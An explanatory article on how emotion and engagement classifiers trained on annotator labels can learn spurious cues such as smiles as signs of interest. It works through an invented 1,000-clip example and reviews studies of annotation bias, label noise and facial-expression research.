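# Spurious cues learned from labels in emotion and engagement classifiers

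## How a classifier can learn a smile as a sign of interest

Emotion and engagement classifiers are programs that use recordings of people, usually video of the face, to judge whether they are happy or angry, interested or bored, engaged or not. Developers build them for uses such as online teaching, video job interviews, mental health care and robots that talk to people. Most learn from recordings that annotators have labelled, adjusting until their outputs resemble the labels. A classifier can score well this way by detecting something other than the state it is meant to detect. For instance, an interest classifier may respond largely to smiles.

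The construct is the state that the builders want to measure, and the label stands in for it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement, in which each label equals a true value plus an error. Supervised learning, the training method just described, assumes that the labels measure the construct accurately.

Valence and arousal are easy to confuse. Valence is how positive or negative an emotion or expression is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. The annotators for *VAD-Net* (2025), a project on facial expressions in education, received roughly these definitions, with excitement and fear as examples of high arousal. Both scales run from −1 to 1 in AffectNet, a collection of more than a million facial images from the web, according to *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025).

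Interest is a state of wanting to attend to or explore something, and it need not be pleasant. People can follow a documentary about a shipwreck with great interest and no pleasure. Psychologists disagree about whether interest is an emotion. In *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024) recount that Paul Ekman called it a cognitive state of focused attention, while Carroll Izard counted it among the emotions.

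Engagement is involvement in a task or conversation. *EduGage* (2026), a dataset of people learning from videos, follows the common division into behavioural engagement (visible participation), emotional engagement (feelings about the material) and cognitive engagement (mental effort). Cognitive engagement is only partly visible from outside, so an observer's label records perceived engagement, or how engaged a person appears. According to *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025), these labels may not match the person's own assessment.

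The Facial Action Coding System divides facial expressions into 46 action units (AUs), each a muscle movement. *The Thrill of Speedy Descents*, a study of mountain bikers, describes a smile as a combination of AU6, which raises the cheeks, and AU12, which pulls up the lip corners. A coder can mark AU12 without deciding what the person feels.

### From labelled clips to a classifier

Training starts with labelled video clips. *PriorNet* (2026) tested its engagement model on several collections of these, including EngageNet, which has 11,311 clips of 127 people labelled at four levels from "not engaged" to "highly engaged", and DAiSEE, which has 9,068 clips of 112 people.

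Software turns each clip into numbers, such as pixel values, action-unit intensities or gaze direction. The model is a formula with many adjustable parameters that converts those numbers into a probability for each label. For each training clip, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the annotator's label. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times. Finally, the developers run the model on clips they held back from training and report how often its output matches the label.

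This procedure contains no definition of interest. The model receives clips and labels, and any feature that helps predict the labels lowers the penalty. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the classifier with the fewest errors chooses, for each input x, the label k with the highest P(Y = k | X = x), the probability of that label given that input. If annotators usually mark people with a certain look as interested, the best classifier of their labels will output "interested" for that look, whether or not the people were actually interested.

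A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but does not reliably track what the classifier is meant to measure where people will use it. A classifier that relies on such a cue is using a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect well-known cases: an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays. Facial features can be spurious cues too. Nearly all the models that Tsangko and colleagues tested recognised emotions less well when the teeth were not visible.

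Labels can come from a model instead of human annotators. In *Social-Qwen* (2026), a large vision-language model labels the valence, arousal and engagement of each person in a group, and a smaller model trains on those labels. The smaller model then learns whatever link between smiling and engagement the labels contain, just as it would from human labels.

### Which clips, and how people labelled them

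Two different faults can tie smiles to the label "interested". Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, separate them with a little probability notation. Let X be a recording and Y its label. Then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) describes which recordings the dataset contains, and P(Y | X) describes how annotators label a given recording. Chen and Joo consider a dataset unbiased only if the product of the two matches reality.

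Composition bias is a link between a cue and a label that comes from the choice of recordings. It enters through P(X), the distribution of inputs. Suppose a team films its interested people at a comedy evening and its uninterested people at a compulsory safety briefing. Every label may be correct, but smiles will still predict "interested" because people smile more at the comedy evening. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut research, classes such links as sampling-induced. It classes links that also exist outside the dataset as world-induced. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, but a classifier that relies on the background will mistake a landbird photographed over a lake for a waterbird.

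Annotation bias enters through P(Y | X). It is a systematic difference in labels between people who show the same relevant behaviour. An annotation convention, the written or unwritten rule by which annotators turn what they see into a label, can produce it: "mark people as interested if they seem to be enjoying themselves" would do so. Chen and Joo studied happiness labels and gender, and their condition for unbiased labels is that men and women with the same AU6 and AU12 have the same chance of the label "happy". (Several web-collected datasets failed it.) For interest, with attention as the relevant behaviour and smiling as the suspected cue, the matching condition is

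P(labelled interested | attention, smile) = P(labelled interested | attention, no smile).

The distinction matters for repair. A team that balances its recordings changes P(X) and leaves the annotators' habits as they were.

### An invented dataset of 1,000 clips

A hypothetical team has 1,000 clips and, unlike any real team, knows for certain who was interested. Each combination of interested or not and smiling or not has 250 clips. Half the smilers and half the non-smilers are interested, so the choice of clips creates no link between smiling and interest. Each clip also contains an attention cue, say a mixture of gaze and posture, that matches interest exactly. Annotators then label the clips as follows.

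| Group (250 clips each) | Labelled interested | Labelled not interested |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, smiling | 240 | 10 |
| Interested, not smiling | 140 | 110 |
| Not interested, smiling | 160 | 90 |
| Not interested, not smiling | 20 | 230 |

The annotators respond to interest and, with interest held fixed, to smiles as well. They label 96% of interested people who smile as "interested", compared with 56% of interested people who don't. Among uninterested people, the shares are 64% with a smile and 8% without. The whole link between smile and label therefore comes from P(Y | X).

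A smile detector, which outputs "interested" for every smiler and nobody else, matches 240 + 160 labels among the smilers and 110 + 230 among the non-smilers, or 740 in all. A perfect interest detector matches 240 + 140 + 90 + 230 = 700. The best possible classifier of these labels uses both cues to output the majority label in each group, and matches 240 + 140 + 160 + 230 = 770.

| Classifier | Agrees with the labels | Right about interest |
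|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 77% | 75% |
| Smile only | 74% | 50% |
| Attention only | 70% | 100% |

The classifier that always identifies interest correctly has the lowest score, four points below one that identifies it no better than a coin toss. The 77% classifier in effect follows the rule "interested if attentive or smiling". It is right about all 500 interested people and all 250 uninterested people who don't smile, but it classifies every uninterested smiler as interested. An auditor who tested it only on interested people would find no errors.

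Half of the 1,000 clips are conflict clips, in which the suspected cue (a smile) and the construct (interest) point to different answers. The smile detector is wrong on all 500. Testing against the labels hides these errors because the same annotators, with the same habits, labelled the test clips. More generally, Delzer and Bender note that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious link as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the model is used in a setting without that link. Finding the cue requires other tools, such as attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the prediction.

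Assuming that the attention cue matches interest exactly is also generous, since real estimates of gaze and posture contain mistakes. Suppose the cue is wrong equally often in all four groups. The best classifier of these labels then uses the cue only if it is right in more than 87.5% of clips. At exactly 87.5%, a non-smiler who appears attentive has a 0.875 × 0.56 + 0.125 × 0.08 = 0.5 chance of being labelled "interested". Below that point, "not interested" is the better guess for every non-smiler and "interested" is still the better guess for every smiler, so the best classifier simply detects smiles. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly reports that models tend to favour a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one. Ease of learning can also lead a model to rely on smiles, because neural networks tend to favour simple features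 and a model that ignores attention altogether loses only three points of agreement with these labels.

### Why the errors do not average out

Of the 1,000 labels, 300 are wrong about interest. That many errors would do little harm if the annotators had made them at random, 75 in each group, because the majority label in every group would then be correct. The best classifier would be the interest detector, which would be right about every person while agreeing with only 70% of the labels. The smile detector would agree with 50%.

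In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy on clean test images still exceeded 90%. They attribute this to the random wrong labels pushing the parameters in conflicting directions that roughly cancel out, which leaves a small but consistent push from the correct labels. The networks also still learned the digits when the errors favoured particular wrong answers, provided the correct label stayed the most common by at least a small margin. The invented dataset does not meet this condition for uninterested smilers, because 160 of their 250 labels are wrong.

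The algebra for two classes is short. Let p be the true probability that a person with a given appearance is interested, and let annotators flip any label with probability α. The probability of seeing the label "interested" is then

q = (1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − 2α)p.

As long as α is below one half, q rises with p and crosses one half where p does, so the more likely label stays the same. Priebe and colleagues extend the result to K classes, where the error rate must be below (K − 1)/K.

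Real labeling errors rarely occur at the same rate everywhere. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, distinguish symmetric errors, which have the same rate everywhere, from class-conditional errors, whose rate depends on the true class, and instance-dependent errors, whose rate also depends on the individual example. In the invented dataset, the annotators mislabel 24% of interested people and 36% of uninterested people, so the rates differ by class. In general, if the two classes have error rates α and β, both below one half, the lowest achievable error can grow by a factor of up to 1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β)), which is about 1.86 here. But the attention cue is exact, so the lowest achievable error is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 1.86. The harm therefore comes entirely from the errors' dependence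 on the smile, since the interest detector would have remained the best classifier if the errors had depended only on whether the person was interested.

Adding more annotators does not correct this error either. Chew and colleagues split label error into a part that belongs to the item, a part that belongs to the annotator and a part that varies between sessions. A vote among many people can cancel out individual habits and fatigue, but not a convention they all share, which acts like a property of the item. If each annotator independently had a 64% chance of marking an uninterested smiler as interested, a majority vote among many of them would mark almost all 250 as interested.

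Systematic labelling errors also distort the score developers use to judge a classifier. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with simulated data for which they knew the correct labels. They corrupted the labels of 3,000 samples, trained a neural network on 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, against the corrupted labels and against the correct ones. When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. When the annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement between annotators its measured accuracy was too high. If the features were only weakly related to the labels, measured accuracy could be too high even when agreement exceeded 0.8 on the kappa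 scale (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), a value that many in their field took as a guarantee of good data. The simulation used a single feature and one simple kind of bias, so its thresholds do not apply to video of faces, but the direction of the effect does. The smile detector, with 74% agreement and 50% accuracy, is an extreme case.

### What a real smile may reveal

Real smiles may carry some information about interest, unlike those in the invented dataset. *The other person's smiling amount affects one's smiling response during face-to-face conversations* notes in its review of earlier work that listeners smile to show that they understand or agree. Someone who does that is probably following what the other person says.

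Pleasure could link smiles to interest indirectly. Dukes and colleagues asked 66 readers, 200 cinema-goers and 189 ice-hockey spectators to rate on seven-point scales how interesting something was and how they judged it in other respects, including pleasantness. With the other judgements held constant, one extra point of pleasantness was associated with 0.25 points more interest among the readers, 0.15 among the cinema-goers and 0.55 among the hockey spectators. Nobody recorded faces, so applying these results to smiles requires assuming that pleased people smile and that smiling people are pleased. The second assumption is doubtful because people also smile when they feel embarrassed or sad, or because the occasion demands it, as *No smile like another* points out.

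There is little direct evidence from faces on whether smiling is linked to interest. In *Skiing and Thinking About It*, none of the emotions that software read from skiers' faces, including happiness, predicted how much interest the skiers later reported. The software had no category for interest, and memory may have altered the reports, so this is weak evidence against a link. The same study cites a description of the interested face, with lowered eyebrows and raised inner brows, that looks much like sadness. *The Nonverbal Communication of Positive Emotions*, a review, found conflicting results about the mouth, with some research connecting interest with an open mouth and some with pressed lips.

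A classifier is not faulty merely because it gives some weight to smiles. The weight is a fault when it reflects the annotators' habits or the choice of recordings rather than how smiling relates to interest among the people the classifier will be used on. That relation probably varies with the setting, since a listener can smile to show a speaker agreement, while a student watching a recorded lecture alone has nobody to smile at.

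## Deciding what the label should measure

A team building an "interest classifier" may want to know what people feel, how they look to others, what they do, or what they learn. Each target needs its own reference measure, the evidence used to judge whether an output is right.

| Target | Reference measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Felt interest | The person's own report | People forget, answer politely or use the word "interest" to mean liking |
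| Perceived engagement | Ratings by several observers | Observers may share a mistaken rule |
| On-task behaviour | Activity logs or coded video | Someone who sits quietly may be listening or daydreaming |
| Learning outcome | Test scores before and after | Scores also depend on ability and teaching |

Researchers are often vague about what an engagement label should measure. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* (Oertel, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 169 papers on engagement with robots and virtual characters. Researchers used the word for interest, sustained attention, immersion and involvement. Some meant engagement with a partner and others meant engagement with a task. Definitions of engagement with a partner often included a feeling, sometimes simply fun. A smile is directly relevant if engagement means enjoying a robot's company, but it is indirect evidence at best if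 engagement means attending to a task.

In the invented dataset of 1,000 clips, annotators labelled 400 of the 500 smilers (80%) and 160 of the 500 non-smilers (32%) "interested", although exactly half of each group was interested. Smiling therefore has a correlation of 0.48 with the label and zero with interest. This makes it a valid cue for predicting what observers would say, but a spurious one if the team wants to know who is interested.

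### Interest without pleasure

Psychologists have disagreed about whether interest is always pleasant. If it is, signs of pleasure are at least some evidence of interest. *Comparing Two Appraisal Models of Interest* (Turner, 2006), a master's thesis supervised by the psychologist Paul Silvia, describes two positions on appraisals, the judgements about a situation that give rise to an emotion. In the 1980s, Smith and Ellsworth asked people to remember emotional experiences and rate them, and concluded that interest involves pleasantness, effort and attention. Silvia left pleasantness out of his account and proposed that people become interested when they judge something to be new and complex and also feel able to understand it.

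Silvia's experiments, as Turner describes them, separated interest from enjoyment. In one, people chose among random polygons with between 4 and 160 sides. Those who felt able to understand complex art picked more complex polygons as the most interesting, but complexity did not predict which polygon people picked as the most enjoyable. In another experiment, readers found an obscure poem more interesting if they had been told something about its meaning.

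Turner then tried unpleasant material. In the first experiment, 77 students looked at 13 paintings, six calming (Monet's water lilies, for example) and seven disturbing (Goya's Saturn devouring his children). They rated each on seven-point scales for interest, enjoyment, novelty and complexity, ease of understanding, and how disturbing it was. Turner analysed the ratings within each person, which removes differences between students who rate everything high and those who rate everything low. Enjoyment did not predict interest; one extra point of enjoyment went with 0.03 points more interest, indistinguishable from zero. Novelty and complexity raised interest and lowered enjoyment. With enjoyment held constant, students found the more disturbing paintings more interesting.

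In the second experiment, with 83 students and 20 paintings, an extra point of enjoyment this time went with 0.49 points more interest, on nine-point scales. Turner again reports that disturbing paintings were more interesting, but this result also holds enjoyment constant. Each point of interest went with 0.575 points more disturbance, and each point of enjoyment with 0.963 points less. If interest and enjoyment ratings varied by about the same amount, a painting that was one point more interesting was also about 0.49 points more enjoyable, so overall it was only about 0.575 − 0.963 × 0.49 = 0.10 points more disturbing. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that unpleasant things can be interesting.

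In the second experiment, the computer secretly recorded how long each student looked at each painting, which is a useful behavioural measure. Students looked longer at paintings they found interesting, but enjoyment had no detectable effect once interest was controlled for. A team whose users can move on when they like could record viewing time to check its labels, because viewing time doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion of a face.

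Showing people paintings in a laboratory is a narrow test. In four studies with 993 participants in total, Dukes and colleagues found that Silvia's two appraisals explain interest in simple stimuli well enough, but they suspect that interest has more than one type. Turner's two experiments gave very different relations between enjoyment and interest, so a team has to measure the relation in the setting where it plans to use the classifier.

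Turner's criticism of Smith and Ellsworth is also useful to anyone collecting self-reports. In everyday speech, people call something interesting when they mean they like doing it, and they probably confuse the two more when they answer from memory. Asking about interest and enjoyment separately, right after each clip, makes this confusion less likely.

### What interested faces look like

Research on interested faces emphasizes signs other than smiling. *Detecting Cognitive Appraisals from Facial Expressions for Interest Recognition* (Soleymani, 2016) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Johnmarshall Reeve showed people interesting and uninteresting videos and studied their faces and bodily responses. The signs that accompanied interest included widened eyelids, parted lips and a still head, none of which requires the lip corners to move as they do in a smile.

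Mortillaro, Mehu and Scherer (2011), in *Subtly different positive emotions can be distinguished by their facial expressions*, questioned the assumption that all positive emotions share the smile and have no distinctive expressions. They coded the action units in expressions of interest, pride, pleasure and joy. *Positive Emotions*, a textbook chapter, describes a comparison of the same four states in which actors combined AU6 and AU12 more when displaying pride and joy than when displaying interest and sensory pleasure. The coders found no difference between interest and sensory pleasure, so these action units cannot be used to tell an interested face from a pleased one. Actors also show what they expect an audience to recognise, which may differ from what people do when nobody is looking.

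Soleymani's own experiment is the closest published test of smiling as a sign of felt interest, because it used spontaneous faces and viewers' self-reports. He filmed 50 people as they looked at 80 pictures and 40 short silent videos and rated each item from 1 to 7 for interest and several other qualities. Software measured 17 action units. AU12 correlated most strongly with interest, but the correlation was only 0.099, so smiling accounted for about 1% of the variation in interest. AU6 followed at 0.071.

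Soleymani suspects that even this weak link between pleasantness and interest comes from the dataset. He thinks very pleasant and very unpleasant things are both interesting, but his collection contained nothing extremely unpleasant. If he is right, this is composition bias, because the choice of pictures tied pleasure to interest. He did not test this hypothesis, and he also mentions that people may be reluctant to say that something unpleasant interested them.

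Soleymani then trained a model on the movements of points around the eyes, brows and lips. Its predictions correlated 0.25 with reported interest, compared with 0.42 for how complex people found an item and 0.45 for how well they felt they could understand it. Some participants hardly moved their faces, and others' interested expressions looked much like pleased ones. He concluded that interest has no unique expression.

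### Happy faces and six measures of engagement

*Facial expression recognition reveals students' engagement in online class* compares one facial cue, happiness, with many possible targets. Hu and Gao (2025) filmed adult learners of Chinese during a 35-minute online lesson, and software scored each face for happiness every ten seconds. The students filled in questionnaires about their engagement, mood and flow (complete absorption in an activity), then watched the recording and reported their pleasure and arousal for every two minutes. Coders also classified what each student was doing. Reading, taking notes and asking or answering questions counted as active on-task behaviour, and listening counted as passive.

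| Measure | Correlation with happy expressions |
|---|---|
| Positive emotional engagement (questionnaire) | 0.31 |
| Behavioural engagement (questionnaire) | 0.15, not significant |
| Flow (questionnaire) | 0.01, not significant |
| Active on-task behaviour (coders) | 0.31 |
| Passive on-task behaviour (coders) | −0.31 |
| All on-task behaviour (coders) | −0.05, not significant |
| Pleasure (report per two minutes) | 0.07 |
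| Arousal (report per two minutes) | 0.11 |

Happy expressions were not significantly related to cognitive engagement either. They were associated with positive feelings about the lesson and active participation in it, and students smiled less when they were listening. A developer might reasonably use smiles to detect active participation, but using them to detect attention would score listening students too low.

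Most of these figures are rough. The questionnaire results come from only 54 students, so a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.53. The coders recorded on-task behaviour more than 99% of the time, which left almost no inattention for smiling to predict. The researchers also excluded 42 volunteers who had their cameras off too much, and those who left them on may be more expressive than most. None of the measures was a test score, so the study does not show whether smiling students learn more.

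### What people feel and what others see

The gap between felt and perceived states is easiest to see when different people judge the same smiles. In *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people play ten rounds of a game, choosing each time whether to split or steal lottery tickets. The players could see each other by webcam but not talk. Afterwards, 100 players watched five-second clips of their own reactions to each result and rated how positive or negative their emotion had been. They then rated their partner's emotions in the same way. Outside annotators, who knew the rules and saw the results, also rated 400 of the clips, and the researchers averaged ten of these ratings for each clip.

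Smiling had a correlation of 0.147 with the players' own ratings, 0.208 with their partners' ratings and 0.509 with the annotators' average rating. Squared, these correlations mean that smiling accounts for about 2% of the variation in what players said they felt and about 26% of the variation in what annotators thought they felt.

Part of the difference comes from averaging, which removes individual raters' quirks and so strengthens any link they share. The size of this effect depends on how closely the annotators agreed. For example, if any two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.3, the figure for a single annotator would be about 0.31, still twice the figure for the players. But developers usually train on averaged or majority labels, so their models learn the stronger link.

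Partners used smiles more selectively than a simple correlation suggests. They took a smile as a sign of pleasure when the result had been good for the smiler, but largely ignored it when the smiler had just lost everything to a thief. The players' own ratings showed no such pattern. Annotators thought people who stole were happier than those people said they were. So knowing the situation does not make observers agree with the people they observe, because observers add their own ideas about how the situation ought to feel.

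All these ratings measured valence, which a smile should reveal best. If smiles are such a weak sign of how pleased people feel, they are probably an even weaker sign of how interested people are. The players' reports are also imperfect, since people who watch their own faces before answering may infer what they felt from what they see.

The advantage of observers' labels is their consistency. Soleymani notes that an earlier project recognised interest better than his did, and he gives two reasons: its participants were more expressive because they were in conversation, and its labels came from outside observers, who are more consistent than people reporting on themselves. But some of that consistency may come from observers' shared habit of judging interest by smiles.

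### How much a face reveals

The choice of target is tied to an old dispute about whether faces show emotions at all. Basic emotion theories, which Paul Ekman did most to popularise, hold that people are born with a set of universal emotions, each with a distinct expression. Constructionist theories hold that people learn emotion categories and build emotions from simpler ingredients such as pleasantness and arousal, in which case there is no reason to expect one expression per emotion. Appraisal theories tie expressions to judgements, such as whether something is new. Soleymani's better results for complexity than for interest fit appraisal theories fairly well.

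Defenders of reading emotion from faces can reply that critics lump different smiles together. Ekman (1988) compared smiles of real enjoyment with smiles put on to hide negative emotions. The muscles around the eyes were active more often in the enjoyment smiles, and traces of disgust, fear, contempt or sadness appeared more often in the masking smiles. When the analysis treated all smiles as one category, the difference between honest and deceptive behaviour disappeared. A classifier that detects only raised lip corners misses these differences between smiles.

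Finer coding helps less in unpleasant situations. Hladký, Cang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the 'Kiss my Ass'-Smile*, put 30 psychology students through an online job interview in which a virtual interviewer belittled their clothes and their answers. Each student then went through the recording with a psychologist and explained every smile, 199 in all. Only 5% of the feelings that the students described were positive. They said that they had smiled to stay polite, to calm themselves, to hide discomfort or to show contempt, and 65% of the reasons they gave had to do with managing the relationship with the interviewer. Smiles that involved the eye muscles, supposedly the genuine kind, also went with shame and insecurity. (The students may have invented some of these reasons afterwards, but few had an obvious motive to deny having enjoyed themselves.)

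The two findings are compatible. Suppose that eye-muscle smiles are three times as common during enjoyment as at other times. If people are enjoying themselves half the time, 75% of these smiles occur during enjoyment. If they are enjoying themselves only 5% of the time, the share drops to 0.05 × 3 / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95), or about 14%. The same cue can therefore be good evidence of enjoyment at a party and poor evidence in a hostile interview, even if the link between enjoyment and smiling is the same in both. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the challenges of inferring emotion from facial movements. Han and colleagues cite it in warning that outsiders' labels are an especially poor guide to feelings when the annotators know little about how an expression arose.

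Sometimes the face may carry almost no information about what the person reports. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people talking with a robot that explained recipes and made deliberate errors, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake, and these reports were the labels. The best model had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same design reached 0.78 on short clips of obvious confusion, which suggests that the method could work when the face carried a signal.

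People did no better with the robot conversations. Seventeen raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and judged 56% of them correctly. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, since only six clips contained a mistake. The raters also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The people talking to the robot had noticed the errors but often did not show it, perhaps because they had a button to press or because the robot never reacted to their faces. The study tested for miscommunication rather than interest, and 20 clips is a small sample. Still, a team that chooses felt interest as its target should be prepared to find that it cannot be judged from silent video. In that case, more annotators or a larger model would not help, and the team would need to use speech or behaviour, or ask people directly.

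### When an impression is the right target

A classifier that learns from observers' labels to rely on smiles may be working as intended, because impressions have consequences. A candidate practising for an interview wants to know whether they will seem interested, and if interviewers respond to smiles, a tool that ignores smiles gives bad advice. Han and colleagues explicitly decline to rank one perspective above another. In their scheme, self-reports suit predicting what people feel and do, partners' judgements suit predicting how a partner will react, and outsiders' judgements suit predicting bystanders' behaviour and biases. For the interview tool, the relevant score is agreement with the labels, and in the invented example the classifier that uses both cues scores higher on this than the perfect interest detector.

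The objection is sound as long as everyone describes and uses the output as an impression. But suppose a school buys the classifier to find out which pupils have lost interest. In the invented dataset, 250 interested people were not smiling, and annotators labelled 110 of them "not interested". Those 110 labels correctly record how the people looked to the annotators, but they are wrong about whether the people were interested. A teacher who acts on such labels will interrupt pupils who were concentrating. Renaming the output "perceived interest" corrects the description, but a teacher who still treats it as interest will keep interrupting those pupils.

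Anyone who chooses a target of this kind also has to specify whose impression counts. In the lottery game, the partners and the outside annotators saw the same faces but gave smiles different weight. Labels from online annotators who watch silent clips may therefore differ from the judgment of a teacher who knows the class, and a smile that predicts the annotators' opinion could be a spurious cue to the teacher's opinion.

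Predicting an impression is also different from endorsing it. If interviewers judge equally attentive candidates by how much they smile, a coaching tool can use a model of those judgments to give candidates a useful warning. An employer who uses the same model to reject applicants applies the interviewers' habit to all of them, including those no interviewer has met.

The best guide to the target is thus the decision that the output will inform. The invented team wants to know whether a recording holds people's interest, so its target is felt interest, and its annotators' labels are only a stand-in. A real team could ask a sample of viewers about interest and enjoyment separately after each clip, record how long they chose to watch, and compare both with the annotators' labels. The most informative clips would be those that viewers found interesting but not enjoyable, because a label that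 actually measures enjoyment is most likely to misrepresent interest there.

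## Checking the annotation instructions for built-in cues

Once a team has chosen what to measure, it can check whether its annotation instructions fit that choice. This check requires no model and can reveal a spurious cue before anyone has labelled a clip. The auditor reads the instructions line by line and lists every visible sign they mention, along with the label it leads to. For each sign, the auditor asks whether someone could be interested without showing it, or show it without being interested.

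The wording of annotation instructions can build a cue into the labels. Suppose the invented team tells its annotators to mark people as "interested" if they look attentive or seem to be enjoying themselves, and the annotators take every smile for enjoyment. If they follow this rule exactly on the 1,000 clips, they will mark every uninterested smiler as interested, as the classifier that used both cues did. If the rule uses "and" instead of "or", they will label every uninterested person correctly but miss the 250 interested people who aren't smiling. In both cases, 75% of the labels are right, and the labels have a correlation of 0.58 with smiling even though interest has none.

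### Rules that name expressions

Some published protocols contain a rule of this kind. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Bimodal Learning Engagement Recognition from Videos in the Classroom*, filmed 28 university students during ordinary lessons. Fifteen graduate students then labelled 33,330 images of them, using these definitions:

| Engagement | Thought and behaviour | Expression |
|---|---|---|
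| Low | Not thinking about the task, yawning, looking away, head or body on the desk | Negative emotions, such as boredom |
| Medium | Thinking about the task, leaning forward, head propped on a hand | None |
| High | Leaning forward, looking at the teacher, board or book, taking notes, listening | Positive emotions, such as happiness and confusion |

A student who takes notes with a blank face fits the high level by behaviour and the medium level by expression, and the definitions include no rule for which takes priority. An annotator who goes by the face will choose the medium level. This could affect many students, because Hu and Gao found that happy expressions were less common when students were listening.

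Annotators can't see whether a student is thinking about the task, so they have to infer it from the other signs, including the student's expression. The definitions count confusion as a positive emotion, perhaps because confused students are often trying to understand something. But a confused frown can look much like an annoyed one, which would count as negative.

Hu and colleagues had annotators label emotional, behavioural and overall engagement separately. An auditor can then compare students with the same behavioural label and check how closely the overall label follows the emotional one. The researchers also state that the labels correspond to the students' self-reports, but they give no figure for the match in their account of the annotation.

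### Working out what a formula does

A numerical scheme looks more objective, but its arithmetic can hide which cues matter. Lin, Tseng and Wu (2026), in *A scalable multimodal framework for learning engagement recognition*, scored emotional engagement in ten-second clips of graduate students at computers. Annotators gave gaze 2 points if the eyes stayed on the screen for more than eight seconds and 1 point otherwise. The mouth got 2 points if it was closed and still, and 1 point if the student was talking, chewing or yawning. The total was

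score = 0.6 × gaze + 0.4 × mouth,

and clips with at least 1.5 points counted as highly engaged. Only four scores are possible:

| Gaze | Mouth | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Moving | 1.0 | Low |
| Away | Still | 1.4 | Low |
| On screen | Moving | 1.6 | High |
| On screen | Still | 2.0 | High |

The mouth has a 40% weight, but it only moves the score within a level and never changes the label. The "emotional engagement" label therefore depends only on whether the student looked at the screen for long enough. This means smiling can't bias the label, but the label also contains no information about emotion beyond what gaze reveals.

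Their behavioural score works similarly, with weights of 0.4 for head posture and 0.3 each for hand movement and body posture, and a threshold of 1.7. Good hand movement and body posture without a good head position add up to only 1.6, so a clip counts as highly engaged only if the head faces the screen and at least one of the other two signs is good. A student who looks down to take notes for three of the ten seconds fails on both scores, although note-taking counts as a sign of high engagement in the classroom protocol of Hu and colleagues.

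The weights came from a pilot study of 30 clips. Annotators' overall impressions of emotional engagement correlated at 0.79 with gaze and 0.48 with mouth activity, and the researchers used these figures to weight gaze at 0.6 and mouth activity at 0.4. The weights therefore reflect how the annotators already judged engagement. If smiles had influenced their impressions and the pilot had measured smiling, the same procedure would have given smiles a large weight.

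### Labels that restrict one another

Annotation software can contain rules too. In *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017), twelve annotators labeled 450,000 facial images with a category, such as happy or sad, and ratings of valence and arousal. The software warned them when a rating fell outside the expected range for the category. For a happy face, the range was above 0 for valence and from −0.2 to 0.5 for arousal. Annotators were told to override the warning if they were confident, but unusual combinations still took more effort to record. Someone who mistakes a polite smile for happiness will therefore tend to give it positive valence as well.

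The ranges also make the agreement figures harder to interpret. Two people independently labelled 36,000 of the images and chose the same category for 60.7% of them. Their valence ratings correlated at 0.82 overall and at 0.95 for images where they chose the same category. People who see the same emotion should give similar valence ratings anyway, but the software also pushed them towards the same range. The higher correlation is therefore partly due to the software.

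AffectNet also has no category for interest. Focused and bored faces both belong under "None", along with sleepy and ashamed ones. When one annotator chose "None", the other agreed only 9.6% of the time and more often chose neutral (22.6%) or anger (16.9%). A team that wanted to identify interested faces would have to pick them out of "None", the least reliable category.

The test labels have one more built-in cue. Mollahosseini and colleagues found the images by searching the web for phrases such as "joyful girl". When two annotators disagreed about a test image and one had chosen the emotion in the search phrase, that emotion became the label. This rule settled 29.5% of the disagreements, so some test labels depend partly on the words someone had attached to the image online.

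### Asking how engaged a student appears

Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, in *The Faces of Engagement*, chose perceived engagement as their target and wrote their instructions to match. They filmed 34 students playing demanding games of memory and logic on a tablet, most of them alone in a room. Trained students watched the recordings without sound and rated engagement on this scale:

| Level | Instruction |
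|---|---|
| 1, not engaged at all | Looking away and obviously not thinking about the task, or eyes closed |
| 2, nominally engaged | Eyes barely open, clearly not "into" the task |
| 3, engaged | Needs no reminder to stay on task |
| 4, very engaged | Deserves praise for engagement |

The researchers asked annotators to rate how engaged the student appeared and discouraged them from guessing what the student was thinking. A still image of someone blinking therefore got a 1. This does little harm if a team averages over many images from the same clip, since a blink takes up only one or two of them.

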